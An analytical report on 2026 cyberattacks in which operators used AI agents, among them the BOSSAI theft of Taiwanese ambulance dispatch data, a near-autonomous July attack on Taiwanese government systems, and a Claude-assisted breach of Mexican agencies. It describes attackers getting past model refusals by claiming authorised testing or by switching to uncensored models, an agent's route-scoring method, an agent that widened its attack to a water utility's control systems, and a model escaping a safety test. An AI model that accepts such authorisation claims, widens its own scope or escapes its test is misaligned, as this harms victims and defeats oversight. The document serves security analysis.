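A police officer who answered emergency calls in the same city was paid more regularly, receiving NT$60,000 a month for more than three years. The officer received a suspended two-year sentence. Two colleagues leaked information without being paid. One had met the funeral director when the director's firm helped with the funeral of that colleague's mother.

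Others have tried to track the ambulances directly. In March 2026, Kaohsiung's fire department found an AirTag, a small tracking device, under one of its vehicles. *高雄3救護車遭偷掛追蹤器 警方火速破案逮殯葬兼差男* (黃, 2026) reported that police arrested a pawnshop employee suspected of working part-time in the funeral trade and of fitting trackers to three ambulances. A tracker shows where an ambulance goes but not why, so it is a poor substitute for a dispatch record.

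### What early contact does to families

In Kaohsiung, funeral staff reportedly arrived while the ambulance crew was still working. Some patients in cardiac arrest can still be saved, but a funeral salesman who arrives during treatment has assumed the patient will die. Relatives who meet him may wonder who told him, and trust the emergency services less the next time they need them.

Police in Taoyuan allege that Su lied about being sent by a public agency, which is worse than pushy selling. The stolen data would have made his claim much easier to believe, because a family that has told only the 119 operator about an emergency has good reason to think that a stranger who already knows about it comes from the government.

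Lai Chia-mei, deputy head of Taoyuan's civil affairs department, told 詹 that a lawful funeral company will not ask relatives to book public funeral facilities as though they were arranging the funeral themselves. An unregistered operator presumably asks this because it can't make the booking in its own name. Families can also look a company up on the city mortuary office's website, though few people will think to do so within an hour of a death.

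### The same trade in Kaohsiung, without AI agents

The Investigation Bureau had broken up a larger operation of the same kind a year earlier. The main suspect was Pan, who was accused of hacking Kaohsiung's dispatch systems. He was 30 and had driven a private ambulance, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hacker detained for selling emergency response data to funeral firms* (2025).

The Investigation Bureau's release *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025) describes how the scheme allegedly developed. In 2021 funeral firms asked Pan to study the systems that dispatch ambulances. The following year he got into a demonstration machine that a maintenance contractor had left reachable from outside and took a large amount of reference material. The material allowed him to extract each call's time, type, address, map coordinates and assigned fire station. The same method then worked in 21 cities and counties,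 nearly all of Taiwan.

Pan built an online platform for his customers, used a mobile phone as the data server and charged each firm a monthly fee. The firms put staff on shifts around the clock to watch for cardiac arrests and serious injuries. The system made more than 30 million connections a year, or almost one every second.

Bureau officers searched Pan's home in March 2025 and carried out two more rounds of searches in June, which covered people at several funeral firms, a broker and two engineers. The Bureau said they had all admitted the offences, and prosecutors released them on bail of between NT$30,000 and NT$500,000.

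Neither the Bureau nor Focus Taiwan mentions AI in the Kaohsiung case. A former ambulance driver, with some help from engineers, allegedly used ordinary programs to supply live calls from most of the country for years. Once someone has access to a dispatch system, a short script can fetch new records every few seconds, and a language model would make this slower and less reliable.

| Method | Place and period | What the buyer received | Reported price |
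|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing a police officer | New Taipei, 2019–2022 | Details of deaths reported to police | NT$60,000 a month |
| Bribing firefighters (alleged) | New Taipei, 2021–2024 | Calls for patients without breathing or pulse; some logins | NT$3,000–15,000 per funeral won |
| Hacking by Pan (alleged) | 21 cities and counties, from 2021 | Live call data with coordinates | Thousands to tens of thousands of NT$ a month |
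| Trackers on ambulances (alleged) | Kaohsiung, 2026 | Positions of three vehicles | Not reported |
| Radios from Yang (alleged) | Taoyuan, 2026 | Crews' radio traffic | Not reported |
| BOSSAI (alleged) | Taoyuan and National Fire Agency, from April 2026 | Time, place and type of calls | Not reported |

If AI agents made a difference in Taoyuan, it was most likely by helping the suspects find a way into the systems. Pan allegedly needed about a year of study and a lucky find at a contractor to get access. The BOSSAI suspects could have had agents read website code and test interfaces at many fire departments at once. This is a guess, because the authorities have not said how the suspects got in or how long it took.

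According to the Bureau, the BOSSAI attacks started about ten months after the last searches in the Kaohsiung case. This timing also suggests how quickly buyers find a new supplier.

### Where Acronis and the authorities disagree

| Question | Acronis | Taiwanese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran BOSSAI? | One person in Hualien | Three suspects |
| Whose dispatch data did they get? | Taipei's | The National Fire Agency's and Taoyuan's |
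| Over what period? | 12 days of live observation, plus stored files | Since April |
| Did they get into the National Fire Agency? | Guessed logins at one portal, with no confirmed access | Yes |

The shared name and the link to Hualien make it very unlikely that these are two unrelated groups. Neither Acronis nor the authorities have explained the differences, so any attempt to reconcile them is inference.

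The difference in the number of people is the easiest to explain, because one of the three suspects could have run the server that Acronis found. The Bureau has not said what each man did. It also had evidence that Acronis lacked, including whatever it learned from Su and the seized phones.

The inquiries may name different cities because they began differently. Taoyuan prosecutors started from a funeral in Taoyuan, so they had reason to look for that city's data first. The Bureau's statement refers to "central and local" fire agencies, which could include Taipei. Acronis saw scans of fire-department systems in five cities. The Hacker News does not name them, but Taoyuan could be one. The records for sale could also have passed through a different server. The suspects allegedly used several rented servers abroad, and a script that collected new calls for a funeral business would not need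 to be on the same one as the agents.

The periods are compatible, because an attack that began in April could still have been running when Acronis started watching. If those 12 days came after Su's arrest, as they probably did, the Taoyuan side of the business might have been winding down. An operator might have turned to Taipei after losing a customer in Taoyuan, or might have been targeting both cities all along.

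The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on the National Fire Agency, because one describes a break-in and the other only failed guesses. Part of the difference may come from what counts as the agency's system. The Control Yuan found that the agency develops dispatch software that many local fire departments install and run themselves, and the apps that Pan allegedly attacked in Kaohsiung were of this kind. Someone who broke into a local installation could fairly be accused of breaking into a National Fire Agency system without getting past the portal that Acronis saw.

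The agency's defence fits this reading. It told the Control Yuan that local departments operate the software and that case details reach the agency only after a case closes. If that is right, a funeral business looking for live calls would get little from a break-in at the agency's headquarters. It is not known whether Taoyuan uses the agency's software.

One simpler possibility is that a guessed password worked before Acronis began watching, or from a server it never saw. Another is that the authorities described a failed attempt as a success. The agency's login records should show which of these happened, and prosecutors will probably need them to prove that part of the case.

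The authorities have not publicly accused the suspects of stealing Taipei's records, the theft that Acronis documented best, and Acronis did not confirm the thefts in the criminal case. Its report would therefore be weak evidence for the Taoyuan charges unless the seized computers link the men to the server.

### What Taoyuan has changed

After the arrests, Taoyuan's fire department announced measures that included monitoring software for individual computers, which suggests that the department was less well protected before. Taiwan grades public bodies by how much security they need. The Control Yuan found that only the Taipei and New Taipei fire departments were graded B, and that the rest, including Taoyuan's, were graded C.

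| Requirement | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security staff | Two | One |
| Vulnerability scans | Every year | Every two years |
| Monitoring software on computers | Within two years | Not required |
| Intrusion detection | Within one year | Not required |

The Control Yuan argued that every fire department qualifies for a B rating because each runs emergency services for a whole region. It also criticised the National Fire Agency for giving its dispatch software the lowest of three protection levels, even though the agency had stressed how vital the system was when requesting funds to build it. These findings concern the rules in force before the BOSSAI arrests, and they support the view that dispatch data was an easy target before anyone used AI agents to attack it.

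A higher grade does not guarantee security, though. Taipei had a B, and BOSSAI's agents still copied its dispatch records and found its patient platform open. New Taipei also had a B while its firefighters shared accounts, a problem the department's own auditors had pointed out in 2021.

Taoyuan plans to change its encryption settings regularly to prevent eavesdropping. If the fire service changes the settings on its radios often enough, a radio that a dealer programmed months ago should stop picking up intelligible speech. This only works if the channels are encrypted and the new settings don't leak to the dealer.

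After anti-corruption officers searched New Taipei's fire department in January 2024, the city limited each ambulance tablet to its own station's calls. It then blocked stations from looking up any case until three hours after it had closed. By then a funeral firm has usually lost its head start, so a bribed firefighter or a stolen station login is much less useful to it. Taoyuan has not announced similar restrictions. The delay does not stop an intruder who reaches the live dispatch system, which the authorities say happened in Taoyuan.

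## The July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government agencies

In early July 2026 a different set of AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. No published evidence connects this attack with BOSSAI, but the two are easy to confuse because both used a team of agents against public bodies in Taiwan, and in both cases researchers found the attacker's own files. The Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau announced the BOSSAI case, and the July agents stole personnel records from the same ministry, according to Blanchard and Satter, reporting for Reuters.

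| | July attack | BOSSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who described it first | Dream, on 12 August | Acronis, on 4 November |
| Length | About four days | From April, according to the Investigation Bureau |
| Main data taken in Taiwan | Government personnel records | Emergency dispatch records |
| How agents shared results | Automatically | The operator pasted text by hand |
| Alleged or suspected operator | Unidentified, possibly Chinese | Three suspects in Taiwan, or one person in Hualien |

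### What Dream recovered

Dream, an Israeli AI and cyber defence company, found the attacker's files during routine monitoring of criminal activity, TechRadar reported. The 160-megabyte online archive held 1,395 files, which document 12 waves of attacks. The attacker had built the system on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent platform. Exploring ChatGPT (2026), a newsletter, notes that the subagents were labelled A to Q and that at most eight worked at once. Each had its own target or technique, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), a detailed account of Dream's findings.

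The agents started from a single government web portal. Its JavaScript code contained the addresses of other interfaces and the settings of the national single sign-on system. The agents used these to map 21 connected government systems. A link in the same code led them to a public documentation site, where they downloaded two sample projects for developers and searched them for flaws. Tenable notes that none of the flaws they found in these projects led to a confirmed break-in.

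The agents got in through more ordinary weaknesses. Developers had left in test interfaces that gave a logged-in session to anyone who requested one. Another interface accepted forged login tokens because it didn't check their signatures. Many employees had passwords based on their staff numbers. The agents guessed the passwords of 85 accounts, using text-recognition software to get past the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep programs out. With 84 of those accounts, they could enter internal systems without any further check.

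The attackers took at least 2,564 personnel records, a full export of a user database and login details for internal databases. A second identity check between the sign-on system and the sensitive systems behind it would probably have kept them from using most of the 84 accounts to reach those systems, but it would not have closed the interface that accepted forged tokens. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that these were two independent failures and that fixing one leaves the other open.

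CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes a post by Dream that describes the agents next "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, where the targets were the nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system. Other news reports are less reliable on this stage. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the attackers "expanded their operations" to the agency and the energy companies, and TechRadar writes that the attack "hit" them. Scanning a nuclear regulator does not show that the attackers got into its systems, much less a power station's. None of these accounts describes any data taken from the later targets.

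Dream's claim that the agents installed backdoors (hidden ways to get back into a system) is also doubtful. Hogue-Spears pointed out that Dream makes the claim in its executive summary but reports in its step-by-step account that a login check blocked the web shell. The agents clearly had access through the stolen accounts, but it is unclear whether they could have returned after the agencies changed the passwords.

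### The dates, and what the ministry confirmed

Tenable dates the attack to 1–4 July. This fits the Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack*, which places the attack over four days at the start of the month. HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack* gives 20 July as the start date, which is probably a misreading of the government's statement. Blanchard and Satter and Focus Taiwan both report that Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on 20 July.

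If Tenable's dates are right, the alerts started 16 days after the agents had finished. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said its monitoring units detected the attack in July but didn't give the day, so they may have detected it while it was still under way. The Financial Times credited Dream with detecting it first. Dream said it had alerted a government in the Asia-Pacific region, but the press accounts don't say when.

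A delay would not be surprising. Hogue-Spears says that in ordinary logs this kind of attack looks like a security scan, which organisations see all the time. The same account's next action on another system reveals the attack, but a department watching only its own website can't see that action. Alarms that count requests from a single address may also miss eight agents working from several addresses.

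The ministry at first declined to confirm any details, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. On 13 August, the day after Dream published, the ministry said it had established the source, methods and extent of the attack and that the affected agencies had dealt with it. It added that the attackers had used backup and test systems to reach other systems, consistent with the forgotten test interfaces in Dream's account.

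Dream is the only source for the figures of 21 systems mapped and 85 accounts compromised by agents. Tenable writes that the ministry confirmed an attack on that scale, but neither the ministry's reported statement nor its monthly security report for July gives the figures. The monthly report does name both OpenClaw and Hermes, and describes a cloud service breach in which data leaked.

It also lists weaknesses that attackers exploited on individual government websites, including SQL injection and flaws that let outsiders download restricted files. These don't match Dream's account very well, because Dream's main findings concern logins and the one suspected SQL injection that SecureWorld mentions turned out to be a false alarm. The ministry may have been describing other websites in the same campaign, or more than one attacker using the same free tools.

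### How the system ranked its routes and changed course

According to SecureWorld, the system used two scores to decide what to try next. The first rated each finding by the evidence for it, such as a positive result from a scanning tool or a manual confirmation. The second rated each full series of steps from an entry point to the data, combining the share of steps the system had already confirmed with the estimated chance of an obstacle the agents could not get past.

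SecureWorld describes the second score as the one figure multiplied by the other. Taken literally, that would put the routes most likely to fail at the top, so the system presumably used the chance that there was no such obstacle:

score = (confirmed steps ÷ all steps) × (1 − chance of a fatal obstacle)

A route with four steps, three of them confirmed, and a 20% chance of a fatal obstacle would score 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. Confirming the last step would raise the score to 80%. A rule like this favours nearly complete routes over mostly unconfirmed ones that might lead to something more valuable.

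The system gave its most successful route, from a guessed password into the internal systems, a 99% chance of success, and the route then worked for 98.8% of the accounts. This is weaker evidence for the forecast's accuracy than SecureWorld suggests. If the formula above is right, a route of ordinary length can score 99% only once every step is confirmed, so the agents had probably seen each part of the route work before they made the forecast, and then repeated it with the remaining accounts. The two percentages also measure different things, since 99% is the chance that the route works at all and 98.8% is the share of accounts for which it did.

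When a technique failed, the system could move to the next route on the list or look for a new technique. In the second case, labelled a "Learning Cycle" in its logs, the agents searched vulnerability databases, security publications and the code-sharing site GitHub for methods that suited the government's software, and used the results in the next wave.

The July system also checked its own findings more thoroughly than BOSSAI. It required a finding to pass six rounds of verification before counting it as confirmed, and it rejected seven false ones. One of these was the suspected SQL injection, which was actually a slow response from an email server. Any false findings that passed all six rounds would appear in the logs as successes. Such a mistake could explain Dream's contradictory statements about backdoors, although nobody has shown that it does.

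These checks make the system look considerably better than BOSSAI, and they took work to build. CyberScoop reported that Dream wrote in a post that a system this capable requires careful adjustment to the task and "takes more work than 'just' running a model". This is in slight tension with another line from the post, quoted in Liu's CNN report *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed". Neither article gives the attack's cost. The statements could both be true if such systems are expensive to build but cheap to run. The danger would then depend a good deal on whether builders share or sell their systems, and this one was in an online archive.

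### Whether it was the first fully autonomous attack on a government

Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, told Liu that this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. A Taipei Times editorial repeated the claim on 21 August without naming Huang. By then, however, the ministry had already said that its investigation found the attackers had combined manual operations with help from AI agents.

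Dream's wording is weaker than Huang's. It called the attack "near-autonomous" and said the system could adapt partway through "without human intervention". That describes how the system behaved once it was running and leaves out what people did beforehand. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told Tenable that people chose the targets, set the goals, assembled the software and reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised test.

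The models at first refused some of the attack steps, and the operation might have stalled without a way around the refusals. SecureWorld and CyberScoop both credit the operators with finding one. Tenable writes that the agents got past their own safeguards, which would be a much more striking kind of autonomy, but Surace's comment in the same article contradicts this. The simplest reading is that a person wrote the claim of authorisation into the agents' instructions. BOSSAI's operator was less successful with commercial models, some of which asked for proof of authorisation. Dream didn't identify the models used in July, so it is impossible to say whether they were less strict or their operator was more persuasive.

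The ministry and Dream were also looking at different evidence. A victim's server records that a request arrived, but usually not whether a person or an agent sent it. The ministry has not said which steps it considers manual or how it could tell. Dream had the agents' workspace, which would show the agents' work in detail but might contain little from a person typing commands on another computer. Dream could therefore have underestimated how much people did, and the ministry could have mistaken some of the agents' work for a person's. Dream sells cyber defence, so it gains from the more dramatic version. The ministry's agencies had just lost data, so it had no obvious reason to make the attackers sound less advanced.

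On this evidence, the attack is best described as "near-autonomous". A security researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* said, "There's still a human in there somewhere." "Fully autonomous" would mean at least that nobody picked the target, and no one has claimed that.

The attack also may not have been the first of its kind. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that it was only "the first one we've heard about". Dream learned of it only because someone had left the archive exposed. CyberScoop also noted that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported stopping what was then described as the first autonomous cyber espionage campaign. That campaign turned out to have needed significant human work too.

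### The suspected link to China

Neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government has named the attackers. The ministry said there were clear signs of an overseas source but didn't name a country. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond when Blanchard and Satter asked for comment. TechRadar's summary nevertheless opens by stating as fact that China launched the attack.

The suspicion rests largely on language. The operator's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Only the script of the messages is evidence about the attacker, since Traditional characters are, as Hogue-Spears put it, "what Taiwanese government files look like". SecureWorld instead describes the Traditional Chinese as the language of the system's analysis of its targets. If so, the system wrote in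 both scripts, and the clue is harder to interpret.

Even the Simplified Chinese is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago. AI agents may have written some of the internal status reports, and a model's choice of script can depend on its instructions or training as well as its user. People in Singapore and Malaysia also write in Simplified Chinese. The script does make a link to the BOSSAI suspects less likely, since people in Taiwan normally write in Traditional Chinese.

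Attackers can rent servers in other countries, as the BOSSAI suspects allegedly did, so an "overseas source" is weak evidence of where the attackers were unless the ministry explains what it found.

The choice of targets is better evidence, because an intelligence service has much more reason than a thief to go from personnel records to a nuclear regulator and seven energy companies. Tenable notes that the sequence fits known Chinese intelligence priorities in Taiwan. It considers a contractor close to the state or a "patriotic hacker" the most likely culprit, with state sponsorship a close second. Tenable also cautions that Dream is the only company to have published an analysis of the archive. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters and, according to Hogue-Spears, has published no indicators of compromise, so outsiders can do little to check the suspicion.

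## Other attacks in which one person worked with AI agents

In 2026, companies and police disclosed at least four other attacks that, like BOSSAI, were each attributed by researchers or police to one person with AI tools. They also disclosed JADEPUFFER, an attack in which the number of people is unknown.

| Case | AI models | Who acted, by the main account | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
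| Mexican government bodies | Claude and GPT-4.1 | One unidentified operator | Researchers found the attacker's records online |
| Data seller in Kaohsiung | Not named | A 38-year-old man, accused | Police saw the data for sale |
| European political organisations | Claude | One French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic investigated misuse of its own models |
| knaithe | A DeepSeek model | One person, possibly in Zhuhai, China | A misconfigured agent exposed the files |
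| JADEPUFFER | Not named | Number of people not stated | The security company Sysdig documented an attack |

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

The largest theft was in Mexico, where an attacker used Claude to break into government networks and copy about 150 gigabytes of data between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, disclosed the breach in late February. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's findings and the responses to them. The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and had it look for weaknesses, write scripts to exploit them and automate the theft. Gambit found evidence that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities.

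Gambit named the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility as victims. But the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco, one of the four states, said the breach affected only federal networks.

The best-known figure, 195 million taxpayer records, exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so the records presumably include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. Even if all 150 gigabytes had been tax data, each record would average less than a kilobyte, roughly a paragraph of text. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's summary, which lists "detailed tax records" and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Unless the attacker had compressed the files, "detailed" probably means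 a database row with a name, an address and some figures, not a full tax return.

The attacker's files indicate how much the person did. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so someone was at the keyboard for much of the attack. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, a separate analysis of the same campaign, reports that the attacker interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it went off course. The agent kept notes in a folder for each victim so it could resume unfinished work in a later session.

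BOSSAI's operator did nearly the opposite, telling the agents not to bother their owner. The attacker in Mexico got into six government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January. Closer supervision may have helped the attacker in Mexico, but so would a better model, since BOSSAI's attacks ran mostly on weak local models.

The role of OpenAI's models in the breach is disputed. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusions and built the tools, while GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements could be true if the requests to process data didn't look like hacking. However, Gambit says ChatGPT also advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chance of detection, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement.

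### An agent that found a water utility's control systems

Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility. Most were scripts the AI had written. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on techniques that were already public.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the utility's office network, Claude came across a server that passes data between the office computers and the systems that monitor and control the infrastructure. Claude rated the server as a valuable target, then read the vendor's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

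In Monterrey the agent widened the attack, whereas a BOSSAI agent that came across a Honduran military system dropped it as out of scope. The person behind the Monterrey attack apparently wanted personal data but ended up trying to get into a water utility's control systems. An agent's choice of targets can depend heavily on how someone words its task, as these cases show. Dragos concludes that AI made industrial systems more visible to an intruder but did not provide any new way to attack them.

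### Anthropic's response, and the contrast with BOSSAI

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, banned the accounts and said it uses such examples to improve Claude. A representative told reporters that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse. The company didn't dispute that the attacker got past the safeguards.

Claude warned early on that the requests looked malicious, and it kept refusing some after the attack had begun. The attacker kept trying and eventually succeeded by presenting the work as authorised testing. Trend Micro notes that Claude refused more often when a prompt named a government body as the target.

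BOSSAI's operator met similar resistance from commercial models but gave up on using them for attacks. The refusals in that case therefore do not show that commercial models reliably turn attackers away. The outcomes could have differed because of the models, their age or the attackers' patience.

### Was the attacker in Mexico alone?

Check Point Research refers to "a single operator". Trend Micro, which studied some of the attacker's conversations with the agent, says only "individual or group", and Live Science describes a small group. None of them explains how it reached its conclusion. One person could have produced the 34 sessions over several weeks, or a few people could have shared an account.

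The evidence for the attack itself is stronger than in the BOSSAI case, where no second company has independently corroborated Acronis's account. Gambit found its material while testing new ways to observe hackers online, and it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. But Trend Micro separately found a server that the attacker had left open, and used technical traces to match it to the same campaign.

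The attacker's identity and motive are still unknown. Gambit doesn't think a foreign government was involved. Check Point Research calls the breach financially motivated, but Gambit said it was not clear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

One possible lead is Operation Escaneo, a later campaign against Mexican ministries that Eventus Security attributes with medium confidence to a group called MexicanMafia. Unit 42, which also tracks the campaign, found that its operators had left a chat interface for commercial AI models open to the internet. The targets and methods resemble those in Gambit's report. If the same people were behind both, the description of a "single operator" would be wrong, but neither company has shown that they were, and attackers in Latin America increasingly use the same models and tools. Trend Micro found a second campaign, against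 Brazilian financial firms, whose methods were so similar that it first suspected a link. It now treats the two as separate, mainly because one attacker worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese.

### The data seller in Kaohsiung

Police in Kaohsiung announced on 6 November 2026 that they had caught a man who allegedly used AI to steal and sell personal data. The suspect, surnamed Lin, is 38 and has a junior-college education but no background in computer engineering, according to *靠AI寫程式竊23萬筆個資轉賣 高雄警逮1嫌估不法所得逾270萬* (徐, 2026). He allegedly built an automated system that broke into poorly protected private and public websites and took more than 230,000 records.

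The case has no known connection to BOSSAI, but the two could easily be confused. The announcement came two days after Acronis published its report, and one of the three BOSSAI suspects is also surnamed Lin. The BOSSAI suspect is 35, and police arrested him in November. Officers searched the Kaohsiung suspect's home in mid-October.

宋 (2026) reported in *AI淪為駭客最強助手！高市警刑大破獲駭客利用自動化工具竊取個資犯罪* that the inquiry began when officers on an online patrol found someone offering personal data from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Thailand for sale on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' addresses. They traced the seller by comparing data from several sources and referred the case to prosecutors as a computer misuse offence. 徐 adds that Lin faces up to four and a half years in prison because some of the data came from public bodies.

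Lin allegedly charged about NT$6 (roughly US$0.20) per record, which would bring in about NT$1.4 million for 230,000 records, but the police estimate that the business earned more than NT$2.7 million. He may have sold the same records to several buyers, or the police may not have found everything he sold. Officers also valued his computers and network equipment at more than NT$3 million, which is more than the business had earned if both figures are right.

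The AI's role is less clear than the headlines suggest. 宋 writes that Lin used it to learn programming and how to set up networks, and 徐 writes that he used it to write code. Neither article establishes that an AI agent chose or carried out any step of an attack, and an "automated attack system" can be an ordinary program that runs the same commands against one website after another. The articles also don't name the model, so nobody outside the investigation can check whether it refused any requests.

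The evidence that Lin worked alone is stronger than in the Mexican case, because the police have a named suspect, his equipment and a record of sales. 徐 describes the equipment as one man's tools, and the police have announced no accomplices. But the case against Lin is still an accusation, and the police could have missed someone who worked with him only online.

### A hacktivist with stolen access to Claude

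Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic calls the case GTG-50029.

The hacktivist used Claude without paying for it, running the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs to the service and determine who is billed. This also disguised the attacks, because the requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. They would be much harder to detect by looking for suspicious accounts, a method an AI provider might have used against BOSSAI's operator.

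The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. That is close to BOSSAI's rate for the organisations it attacked, though Acronis and Anthropic may define a target differently. The hacktivist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. About 140,000 records from a campaign management platform included people's political opinions.

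The hacktivist then combined this material with older leaks in a dark-web search engine, where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. The hacktivist aimed to make the data public, whereas the BOSSAI suspects allegedly sold theirs. Publishing it could put the people listed at risk from anyone who dislikes their politics.

Some of the hacktivist's technical work was better than BOSSAI's. The system used separate subagents to survey targets, review code, and check findings from different AI models. Checking findings was the step BOSSAI most obviously lacked. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully against at least four sites.

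Anthropic doesn't report how skilled the person was beforehand, so it's unclear whether the case proves, as Anthropic says, that AI can turn a low-level activist into a serious threat. Someone who sets out to build a custom scanner for stolen keys may already have been a capable programmer.

Anthropic also says that one person built the entire search platform, but it doesn't fully explain how it knows, and its heading for the case refers to "hacktivists". Stolen keys make it harder to count the people involved, because the accounts belong to others. Anthropic probably based its claim on the conversations, which it could read and which might show one person's language and habits. Outsiders can't check that, although the company published the network addresses and domains involved.

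### When a lone operator has colleagues

Anthropic's report also describes another French-speaking operator, known as frkoo, who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Frkoo ran this system alone but may not have been a lone attacker, because Anthropic suspects frkoo of being an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private.

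An affiliate doesn't have to find buyers or work out from scratch how to extort a company. Someone who saw only frkoo's servers might well have reported a lone attacker, since only one person was operating them. The BOSSAI attacker could also have had help from others that wasn't visible.

### knaithe and JADEPUFFER

Unit 42 traced the operator known as knaithe or KnYuan to Zhuhai with moderate confidence. According to Tenable, the exposed files included target lists, attack scripts and logs of the agent's sessions. The operator used the agent platform Hermes with a DeepSeek model to look for weak installations of Langflow and n8n, two tools that companies use to build automated workflows.

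The confirmed results came from manual work by the operator, who took data from three Citrix NetScaler systems, which manage traffic into company networks, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. According to Tenable's summary, the autonomous scans led to no confirmed break-ins.

Tenable nevertheless concludes that a solo operator had built tooling comparable to what the attackers used against Taiwan's government in July. Both used Hermes, but the July agents guessed their way into 85 accounts, while knaithe seems to have used agents to search and to have done the breaking in personally.

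JADEPUFFER is closer to the popular idea of an AI attacker. It got in through a known flaw in Langflow and then extorted the owner of a database. Sysdig recorded the agent failing to add a login, identifying a missing software component as the cause, and sending corrected commands within 31 seconds. A person could hardly have done this so quickly, so it is good evidence that software was running that part of the attack.

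Tenable calls JADEPUFFER an "actor", which can mean a group or an individual, so the term doesn't show how many people were behind the attack. Until someone identifies the people involved, the case belongs with attacks by AI agents rather than attacks by individuals.

### How typical these attacks are

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many attackers work alone with AI. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it has found, not typical misuse. Tenable counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but in at least one, an AI model escaped from a safety test and there was no attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted a year of attacks by technique, and Verizon used some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. A collection of only AI-enabled attacks can't show what share of all attacks they represent.

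*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's research team Talos, gives the best view of more ordinary attackers. Talos collected the logs that AI coding tools leave on users' computers. It found three main uses of the tools: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and looking for security flaws, sometimes legitimately. Talos doesn't say how many people the logs cover, and it could study only those who had left logs behind, so its cases show the range of what attackers do but not how often they do it.

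Many of the people in the logs appear to have been working alone, and the results vary enormously:

- A person with little grasp of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. This person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already, but had trouble getting the software to work on them.
- A Brazilian tester, possibly working with permission on some jobs, had an AI try about 1.9 million passwords against one website without a single successful login.
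- A French-speaking operator ran a largely automated search for passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 systems, and the files suggest that data came from 54 of them, or 0.6 per cent.
- A Spanish-speaking operator's agent broke into an app on the messaging service Telegram and copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

The third case looks a lot like BOSSAI, with a huge list and a small yield. The fourth resembles BOSSAI in that the operator switched to an uncensored model after the first one refused to look for weaknesses. Talos found that the new model worked quickly and effectively. BOSSAI's altered models were slow and often wrong, so switching models evidently doesn't always hinder an attacker as much as it seems to have hindered BOSSAI's operator.

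BOSSAI was more ambitious than most of these operations. A Turkish-speaking operator in the logs had AI on three servers and asked whether one could direct the others, but Talos found no evidence that such a system ever worked. BOSSAI's operator did get nine agents working. Talos also describes a more advanced private toolkit, Hephaestus, which could carry out an attack without supervision, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. It was used in several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia.

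The commercial models resisted unusually strongly in the BOSSAI attacks. In most of the logs from the other attacks, a simple claim to have permission was enough to get the model to comply. The refusals had little effect, and some came after the model had already written the tool.

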